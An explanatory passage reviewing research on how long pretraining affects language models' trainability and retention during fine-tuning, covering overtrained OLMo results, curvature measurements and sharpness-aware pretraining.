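The most direct evidence on trainability comes from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, whose models became slower at learning Vietnamese. Larger models could train for longer before slowing down, but this delay grew more slowly than model size. If it grew with the square root of size, for example, a model 100 times larger could train only ten times as long before slowing down. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so larger models might still decline. The researchers also found a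 loss of plasticity when the mix of languages stayed constant, so the loss does not require abrupt task changes.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also studied long training on a fixed mix of data in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following, the new task, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions, which tested an old ability. When they fine-tuned the model to handle images, only old abilities suffered. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

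Springer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They pretrained a 30-million-parameter model for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned each version on six datasets, using the learning rate that worked best for the new task. With very long pretraining, results eventually got worse on the new data for two datasets and on the original web text for four. Only one dataset showed both declines, so learning new data and retaining old data can fail separately.

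They also fine-tuned copies of each saved model at several fixed learning rates, which resembles the step-size test that could separate the two curvature accounts. At high learning rates, extra pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new data. This fits growing sharpness better than vanishing curvature, because larger steps should help on a loss that is too flat. However, large steps can also destroy useful features from pretraining. The researchers also measured performance on held-out examples, which depends on generalisation as well as trainability.

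In another test, they added random noise to the weights, and the same amount of noise raised the pretraining loss more in models that had been pretrained longer. For small noise of equal variance in every weight, the average increase is half the variance times the total curvature, which is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The result therefore suggests that the total curvature of the pretraining loss grew, but the test did not measure the curvature of the new loss.

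The same distinction between retention and trainability applies to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). Watts, Li and colleagues pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with ordinary training. In a billion-parameter model, using the method only for the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining reduced the drop in benchmark scores after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%. These comparisons match the models on how well they learned the new data, so they show better retention but not better trainability.

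Watts and colleagues also measured curvature directly. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by roughly

½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖²

and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The curvature κ along the fine-tuning direction rose as pretraining continued, but more slowly with sharpness-aware minimisation. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining.

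Curvature of the pretraining loss can still restrict new learning if the model has to keep its old abilities. If the pretraining loss may rise by no more than F, the weights can move at most about √(2F/κ), where κ is the curvature. With F = 0.1, this limit is 0.2 when κ is 5 and 0.1 when κ is 20. The sharper model may then fit the new data less well, even if it could learn them just as easily when forgetting didn't matter.
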